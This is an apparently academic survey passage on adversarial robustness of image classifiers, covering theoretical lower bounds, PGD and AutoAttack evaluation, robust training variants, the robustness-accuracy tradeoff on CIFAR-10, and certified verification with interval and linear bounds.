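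Some inputs cannot have a clear ball because their classes overlap or nearly touch. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on such data. With k examples in each of two classes, they paired examples from opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart, using each example at most once. Each pair forces at least one error. If m is the largest possible number of pairs, the lowest robust error is exactly m/(2k).

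They applied this to classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. In ℓ∞, the classes were so far apart that the result was uninteresting. In ℓ2, overlap made some errors unavoidable at large radii, but adversarially trained networks made more than this minimum. Training failed completely at a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classes were better separated than the MNIST classes.

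Overlap between classes can rule out robustness even when clean accuracy is high. Suppose that each of 10,000 coordinates has mean 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier has a clean error of 2.3%. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.01 can halve the difference between the means, which raises the lowest possible error to 16%. At ε = 0.02, the attacker can make the two classes' distributions identical, so no classifier does better than chance.

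Noisy labels are a less harmful kind of overlap. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) spread inputs evenly over two squares with a gap of 2 between them, and give each input its square's usual label with probability 0.7. No classifier can exceed 70% accuracy, but one with its boundary halfway between the squares reaches 70% and keeps its predictions stable up to an ℓ∞ radius of 1. They prove that training for robustness does not reduce clean accuracy if at least one classifier with the highest possible accuracy keeps its label throughout the ball around almost every input. Without such a classifier, putting enough weight on robustness does reduce it.

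Equally accurate classifiers may also differ in robustness. In another example from Suggala and colleagues, many coordinates are zero for every input. The gradient for the weights on these coordinates is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values. Small changes to these coordinates can fool the resulting linear classifier on at least 95% of inputs, even with unlimited training data.

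### How much data and how large a network

Learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). One training example is then enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

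Robustness takes more examples because of the ℓ1 norm in the linear distance formula. Let the weights be the average of n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A typical clean input then has a score of about d. Averaging leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight, which adds about dσ/√n to the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can use this noise to move the score by about εdσ/√n. To keep this below d, n must be larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%.

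How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the data. When every coordinate is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers need many more examples for robustness, unless each coordinate is first rounded to the nearer of the two values. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, which may be why ℓ∞ robustness is easier there than on CIFAR-10. The quadratic network on the spheres reached near-perfect accuracy with a million points but did not learn the correct coefficients, so it also needed more data for robustness.

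A robust classifier may also need a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n noisy labels more closely than the noise level. They proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of such a function is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Their proof uses isoperimetry differently. When data evenly fill a space of high dimension d, a function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so any one such function matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the labels. A smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, while about n can be enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

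For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that this means 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They call the estimate highly speculative because it depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs. The theorem concerns the function's steepest point, which may be far from the data, so a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that the boundary is close to an image. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another.

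In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed that about Nd parameters are enough to give each of N well-separated training examples a clear ball. But they proved that for some distributions, low robust error on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the radius is tiny. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number grows exponentially with k instead. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) links this difficulty to training, arguing that networks fit simple features first and neglect more complex robust ones.

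These exponential requirements apply to the worst distributions, which do not include the spheres. The quadratic network had about 500,000 parameters for 500 dimensions, and with unlimited data it learned a boundary that made no errors on either sphere.

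## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, whereas the quadratic network had unlimited data on the spheres. Ordinary training on these images leaves the decision boundary within 8/255 of almost every photograph. Adversarial training instead minimizes the highest loss in the ε-ball around each training example, which has to be found by search when the network is deep.

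Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where L is the loss of a network with weights θ and the expectation is an average over examples. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the 2013 evasion algorithm. For each image, training goes through four steps:

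1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the ball, which for ℓ∞ means clipping any coordinate that has moved by more than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss at the final point, using the original label.

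On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 intensity levels each in a ball of radius 8. Each weight update then needs eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

If the search ends at a point with the wrong label, the boundary runs between that point and the image. The update raises the score of the correct class at that point, and once this score is the highest, the boundary has moved out past the point. Any misclassified point the next search finds must then be elsewhere in the ball. If the search always found the worst point and the loss were smooth, Danskin's theorem would guarantee that a small enough update lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss at the points the search found fell steadily during training.

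A cross-entropy loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half. So if the maximum loss over a ball is below log 2, the model classifies every point in the ball correctly. But PGD computes the loss only at the points it visits, which gives a lower bound on the maximum, so failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find points with much higher loss. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist, and the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, too many to check individually.

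The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could learn to give every image the same label, even when ordinary training of the same network worked well. Networks trained at a large radius against a weaker attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method, learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces but had no robustness against PGD.

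### Why weak attacks mislead

In the 2017 experiments, a wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. It labelled 86.0% of images correctly when the perturbations were computed against an ordinarily trained copy, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and a stronger attack could lower that figure.

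Even PGD can fail for numerical reasons. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks with the total probability assigned to the wrong classes. When the correct class's score is 20 higher than the next highest, that probability is around 2 × 10⁻⁹ or a little more. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't move the decision boundary, but it makes the probability too small to represent in single precision. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the network looks robust.

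Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

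where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this ratio. The third attack, like DeepFool, looks for the shortest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients at all. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

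For plain adversarial training, accuracy under many steps of PGD is close to accuracy under AutoAttack. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, measured one such network's accuracy as 54.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 36.7% under 40 steps of PGD and 35.9% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack matters most for defences that interfere with gradients, as some of the recent record-setting ones do.

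### How far the boundary moves

Measuring robust accuracy at many radii shows how the distances to the boundary are distributed. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) used the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack to do this for two ResNet-18 models, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially at 8/255.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
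| 0 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not reported | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 12.0% |

If misclassified images count as distance zero, adversarial training raised the median distance to the decision boundary, as far as the attacks could find, from just under 1/255 to just under 8/255. The ordinary network is more accurate on clean images, but the adversarially trained one is more accurate once an attack can change each pixel value by a single intensity level.

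The boundary doesn't move away from every image. Xu and colleagues, whose definition of the score gap φ appeared in the first section, derived a formula for its speed. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an image x, and R the distance between them. As the weights θ change over time,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi_y(\hat{x}) \cdot \dfrac{d\theta}{dt}}{\|\nabla_x\, \phi_y(\hat{x})\|_*}.$$

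The numerator is the rate at which training raises the score gap at x̂, and the denominator is the gap's steepness there, measured in the dual norm. This is the linear distance formula applied to a moving boundary. Xu and colleagues computed these speeds during adversarial training and found that the boundary was moving away from some vulnerable images while moving towards others. All images share the same weights, so an update that increases one image's distance from the boundary can reduce another's. PGD also searches for the point with the highest loss, which may be far from x̂. Xu and colleagues' method prioritizes increasing the smallest distances.

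Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that the average distance to the decision boundary also declines during adversarial training, though later and less severely than in ordinary training.

### Other ways to treat distance

The min-max objective asks for the correct label everywhere in the ball. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates correctness from stability. Robust error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong plus the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. TRADES has one term for each:

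$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta)\big) \right].$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The second term doesn't use the label, so it penalizes any change in the output within the ball, even around a misclassified image. Raising β, often set to 6, gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

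Both objectives use the same radius for every image. A search at 8/255 may end far on the wrong side of the boundary for an image 2/255 away from it, while an image 12/255 away produces no error and contributes little to training. MMA, or max-margin adversarial training (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), adapts the radius to each image. For a correctly labelled image, it searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, then trains the model to lower the loss at that point. This raises the score gap at the nearest boundary point, which by the speed formula increases the image's distance from the boundary. A misclassified image has no distance to increase yet, so MMA trains on it unmodified. MMA also stops trying to increase an image's distance once it exceeds a chosen maximum.

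Liang and colleagues assign the radii in groups. They take a network already trained at 8/255, use DeepFool to estimate each training image's distance from the decision boundary, and give misclassified images a radius of zero. The 40% of correctly classified images closest to the boundary get a radius equal to the largest distance in their group. The next 30% get their group's average distance, and the farthest 30% get the smallest distance in theirs.

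Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argued, in *Reducing excessive margin to achieve a better accuracy vs. robustness trade-off*, that adversarial training moves the boundary further than it needs to along some directions, and that this excess reduces accuracy. Their method adds examples in the same direction from the image as the adversarial ones, but further away, and deliberately gives them the wrong label. This keeps the boundary from moving too far from the image.

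Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli illustrated the problem with a three-dimensional toy dataset, which Yi and colleagues reused. The two classes form noisy concentric circles parallel to the plane of the first two coordinates, and only the third coordinate separates them completely. A small network with ordinary training reached 100% accuracy and 56% robustness. Standard adversarial training raised robustness to 77% but cut accuracy to 92%. Moving a data point along the third coordinate then never took it across the decision boundary, so the network had in effect stopped using that coordinate.

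TART, the method of Yi and colleagues, reached 96% accuracy and 79% robustness on the same data. It assumes that images lie near a low-dimensional surface, and splits each adversarial change into a component along the surface and a component pointing off it. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, estimates the surface. In each batch, TART trains on adversarial versions of the half of the images whose changes have the largest components along the surface, and on the unmodified images from the other half.

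On CIFAR-10, TART raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 35.9% to 36.6%. Both robust figures are low for the field, partly because the experiments left out the usual random crops and flips, which don't work with surface estimates computed in advance. Training on more unmodified images might raise clean accuracy regardless of which images they are. To test this, a control on synthetic data reversed the choice of which images to leave unmodified but kept their number the same. In 100 dimensions with four classes and a radius of 0.03, TART had 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. So the selection matters, at least where the surface is known exactly.

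The theoretical argument is weaker. It bounds the difference between clean and adversarial error by four times the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. If clean images lie on the surface and adversarial ones lie off it, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because error rates can differ by at most 1.

### The record and its price

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks by AutoAttack accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all the networks in the ranking with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 is MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The newest networks in the ranking date from 2024.

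MeanSparse modifies a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images that supplement CIFAR-10. They found that earlier record networks had used computation inefficiently, and a better balance of these factors gave 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much computation is added, and that large gains toward that limit would require an impractical amount of computation.

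Amini and colleagues inserted a simple operation before each activation function in this finished network. If a value is within a fraction of a standard deviation of its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. The idea is that such small deviations carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points, while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.57 points.

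The operation is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero, and some of the gain in accuracy could come from depriving the attack of a gradient to follow. Amini and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the operation still raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also wrote an attack that avoids changes the operation would erase. The operation had raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 51.6% to 53.9%, and the new attack lowered it to 53.6%. Most of the gain remained on this smaller network, but the tests don't cover the record network, so the 75.28% figure is less certain than one for plain adversarial training would be.

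Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also starts from the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and replaces the final layer with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. Wang reports 76.4% robust and 91.9% clean accuracy, but measured robustness with a custom set of attacks, so the result is not a new AutoAttack record. The original network scored 74.1% under those attacks, slightly more than its AutoAttack figure. The typical examples also depend partly on the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on those images too, and a ball around one image doesn't fully describe what an attacker could change.

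Robustness papers usually compare a network's clean accuracy with that of other robust networks, which hides how much accuracy robust training loses. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 had an average clean accuracy of 87.5%, 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 7.9 points for the 41 entries with an exact match, where it ranged from 2.2 to 15.8. The record network is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, but it has no exact match because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with its architecture.

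These matched figures are approximate because the ordinary accuracies come from other papers with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust networks used extra training data. Comparisons within a single study give similar or slightly larger drops in accuracy: 7.9 points for Mądry and colleagues, 9.2 for Yi and colleagues and 9.8 for the ResNet-18 in the table above. The drop also depends on the task. Bunzel's average over all architecture matches was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but 17.5 for CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

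### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the two conflict for some data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the many other coordinates has mean ηy, for some small η, plus independent normal noise. Together, these other coordinates predict the label almost perfectly, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η can give them exactly the distribution they have in the other class.

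Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The first coordinate points to the wrong class in 5% of inputs, and the classifier can afford to be wrong on at most a fifth of these. So when the two kinds of evidence conflict, it must follow the weak coordinates at least four times out of five. Now the attacker shifts the weak coordinates of an input whose first coordinate is right. The evidence conflicts again, and the classifier again follows the weak coordinates at least four times out of five, this time to the wrong label. In general, a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies a robust accuracy of at most

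$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

or 19% here. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, provided the radius is below 1. The theorem covers every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a larger network helps.

The proof works because the attacker can make one class look like the other. That doesn't appear to be possible on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found the classes to be several times further apart than the usual ε. They argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but current training fails to find it. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes a similar view from Nakkiran, who constructed a problem on which linear classifiers cannot combine low clean error with low robust error, and attributed the conflict to classifiers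 that are too simple. The small networks that collapsed under PGD training fit this explanation.

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues complicates the argument from separation. They showed people the altered images that fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. The study was small, but if it is right, images of different classes can be closer together than the distances within the dataset suggest, and the ball of radius 8/255 is too large for some photographs. Part of the missing robust accuracy would then be unattainable, and a network that reached 100% would be giving labels that people reject. The record is still about 15 points below the estimated ceiling.

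Much of this remaining gap comes from the difference between training and test images. Amini and colleagues attacked two leading networks on both, using one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks at 8/255:

| Network | Training: clean | Training: robust | Test: clean | Test: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet | 99.2% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| WideResNet | 99.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 73.5% |

Accuracy and robustness hardly conflict on the training images. These networks can represent a decision boundary that avoids nearly all 50,000 ε-balls around them, but the boundary cuts through a larger share of the balls around new images.

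Longer training can make this worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Stopping at the peak gave about as much robustness as most refinements researchers had proposed by then. Amini and colleagues also kept the best epoch of their ResNet-18, but they chose it by its robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the model's reported figures slightly too favourable.

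Geometry suggests why balls around training images give so little protection elsewhere. Suppose a new image is at distance a from the nearest training image of its class. A ball around that training image is certain to contain the new image's ε-ball only if its radius is at least a + ε. Training at radius ε therefore guarantees coverage of the new image's full ε-ball only when a is zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, prove that when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the balls around the training points can cover a vanishing share of the surface's neighbourhood.

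In the example, the two classes are parallel k-dimensional plates at distance 2. A learner that guarantees correct labels only inside the ε-balls around its training points needs on the order of 2^(k/2) times as many points as a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest training point. For k = 20, that is about a thousand times as many. Real networks do better than this worst case and are robust on over 70% of test images. The proof shows that correct labels inside the balls don't fully explain this robustness, so the rest must come from how the network extends its decision boundary between the balls.

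Morris and colleagues approached the cost as a question about the position of the boundary. They compared the ideal boundary for clean data, where the two classes are equally likely, with the boundary that minimizes the error under attack. In one dimension, let class 1 lie mostly to the left of the threshold t and class 0 to the right. The attacker causes an error on any class-1 input to the right of t − ε and any class-0 input to the left of t + ε. Writing ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the densities of the two classes, the best threshold satisfies

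$$\rho_1(t - \varepsilon) = \rho_0(t + \varepsilon).$$

If the density of class 1 falls three times as steeply as that of class 0 rises, the solution is ε/2 to the right of the ideal threshold. If the two densities are equally steep, the solution is at the ideal threshold.

Morris and colleagues prove that, for two classes in any number of dimensions, the displacement is at most a constant times ε when the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε when it may have corners. Earlier bounds, of order ε^(1/(d+2)), became useless as the dimension d grew. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, a small radius can therefore move the boundary only a little.

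The theorem implies much less about CIFAR-10. The constant in the smooth case can grow in proportion to the dimension. For CIFAR-10, the dimension times ε is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞. The version for finite data requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 would be more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰. The theorem also assumes that both classes have positive density on either side of the ideal boundary, so that they overlap there. If photographs of different classes are separated, many boundaries are equally accurate on clean images, and moving between them need not reduce accuracy.

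## Proving a ball clear with interval and linear bounds

All the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 above come from attacks, which can miss an adversarial example even after a long search. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts could not change the label of one image of an 8. An exhaustive search then found a point in the same ball that the network classifies as a 2.

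A proof has to cover every point in the ball, including those a search misses. The usual method computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. If the correct class scores highest throughout that range, no point in the ball changes the label. The range may also include outputs that no input in the ball produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

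### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Each pixel starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, it is convenient to store the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the ranges:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. As with a linear classifier's score, a unit in the first layer can move by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits of its output.

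After the last layer, the ball is clear if the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score. Gowal and colleagues tighten this step by merging the last layer with the subtraction of one score from another. Suppose two classes have scores h + 1 and h, where h lies between 0 and 2. Separate limits allow a score of 1 for the first class and 2 for the second, even though the first score is always 1 higher than the second. The whole computation takes about as much computing as two ordinary passes through the network.

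Interval bounds ignore how units depend on each other. Consider a network with one input, whose output is the score gap between the correct class and its rival:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.1.$$

The output is always 0.1, so there is no decision boundary. At x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1, each ReLU ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The two ReLUs always have the same value, but IBP bounds them separately. It combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the opposite combination gives 0.3. The range from −0.1 to 0.3 includes negative gaps, so IBP cannot prove the ball clear.

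### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep this dependence because they describe each unit as a function of the input. In the example, both ReLUs have positive inputs throughout the ball, so each outputs x. The score gap is then x − x + 0.1, so the x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.1.

A ReLU whose input can have either sign isn't linear, so the method encloses it between two lines. If the input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for any slope α from 0 to 1

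$$\alpha a \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

Move the example to x = 0.05, where the ball runs from −0.05 to 0.15. The upper line is 0.75x + 0.0375. Using the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the one with the minus sign gives

$$f(x) \ge \alpha x - (0.75x + 0.0375) + 0.1 = (\alpha - 0.75)\,x + 0.0625.$$

With α = 0.75, the bound is 0.0625 everywhere in the ball, so the proof succeeds. With α = 1, its lowest value is 0.05, which is still enough. With α = 0, the lowest value is −0.05, which is no better than the interval bound.

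CROWN (2018) extends this to deep networks by working backwards from the output. It replaces the units in each layer with their bounding lines until it has a lower bound on the score gap that is linear in the pixels. The minimum of that bound over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients, as for a linear classifier. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

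Wong and Kolter derive similar bounds with linear programming. The lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 and the upper line enclose each ReLU in a triangle, and finding the smallest score gap that the triangles allow is a linear program. As Gowal and colleagues explain, any feasible solution to the program's dual gives a valid bound, so Wong and Kolter write down one such solution instead of solving the program. In the example, their choice corresponds to α = 0.75, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

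Methods like these are called convex relaxations because they replace the set of values a unit can take with a larger convex set. A relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can fail to prove that a clear ball is clear, whatever slopes are chosen. For the same network at x = 0 with ε = 0.3, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.15. At the centre of the ball, the triangles allow the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 0.15, which gives a score gap of −0.05. The proof therefore fails, although the true gap is still 0.1 everywhere.

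### Splitting units into cases

Splitting the ball at x = 0 solves this problem. Where x is positive, both ReLUs output x, and where it is negative, both output 0. The score gap is 0.1 in either case.

Branch and bound applies this idea to whole networks. If linear bounds can't prove the ball clear, the verifier picks a unit whose input can have either sign and treats the two signs as separate problems. It drops a case once the bounds prove it clear, splits the cases that remain, and stops if it finds an adversarial example. When every unit's sign is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. Given enough time, the method always reaches an answer, but k undecided units can lead to 2^k cases.

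Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½. For true-or-false values a, b and c, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if they violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. For each variable, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of all the clause units and variable expressions, which reaches 1 somewhere in the ball exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks could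 therefore also solve all such formulas quickly.

### What verifiers can prove now

Many problems are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest with 13 entrants. One benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, and four tools solved all of them. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound.

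On two CIFAR-100 networks, one almost identical to a ResNet-18, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 images within 100 seconds each, proving 127 robust and finding counterexamples for 33. These images were harder than an average sample because the test's designers had left out those that plain CROWN could verify. But the networks had been trained with CROWN bounds, which makes a network easier to verify. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow only one pixel to change.

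Attention-based networks are harder to verify. For two very small vision transformers, with two and three layers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases at a radius of only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and a false proof would be hard to detect on this one because its designers had removed images with known adversarial examples.

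Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. A certificate's reliability therefore depends on the software that produces it and the floating-point arithmetic that software uses. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Training on the bounds

Verifiers do poorly on networks trained without using bounds. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and it classified 72.4% of test images correctly under a strong attack. A branch-and-bound verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten.

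Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. Let z be the scores on the clean image, and ẑ the worst-case scores from IBP, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others. Gowal and colleagues minimize

$$\kappa\, L(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\hat z, y),$$

where L is the cross-entropy and κ sets the weight of clean accuracy. The loss on ẑ is at least as high as the loss at any point in the ball, so if it is below log 2, the ball is clear.

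Gradient descent can lower this loss by moving the boundary away from the image or by changing the weights so that the bounds become tighter. Tightening alone can be enough, as in the one-line network. If both copies of ReLU(x) are replaced with ReLU(wx) for a positive weight w, the output is still 0.1 everywhere, but the interval lower bound at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1 becomes 0.1 − 0.2w, which is positive when w is below ½.

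The same thing happens in real networks. For a CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained this way at 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a much slower exact solver raised this only to 32.0%. At 2/255 the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%. Training was stable only if ε started at zero and rose slowly to its final value. On a small MNIST network, an epoch of this training took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

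### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with linear bounds has often produced worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and Mao and colleagues both cite earlier work that attributes this to the shape of the loss. Tighter bounds can make the loss jump or change very sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes gradient descent less effective.

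A single ReLU can show such a jump. CROWN commonly uses a lower line of slope 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and of slope 0 otherwise. Suppose the ReLU's input can vary by up to 0.1 either side of a centre. As the centre moves from just below zero to just above it, the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the lower bound on the output drops from 0 to about −0.1, while the interval lower bound stays at 0.

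Melis and colleagues also cite evidence that training with IBP makes a network's interval bounds tighter relative to its true outputs, while training with other relaxations does not. A normally loose bound may therefore be fairly tight on a network trained with it.

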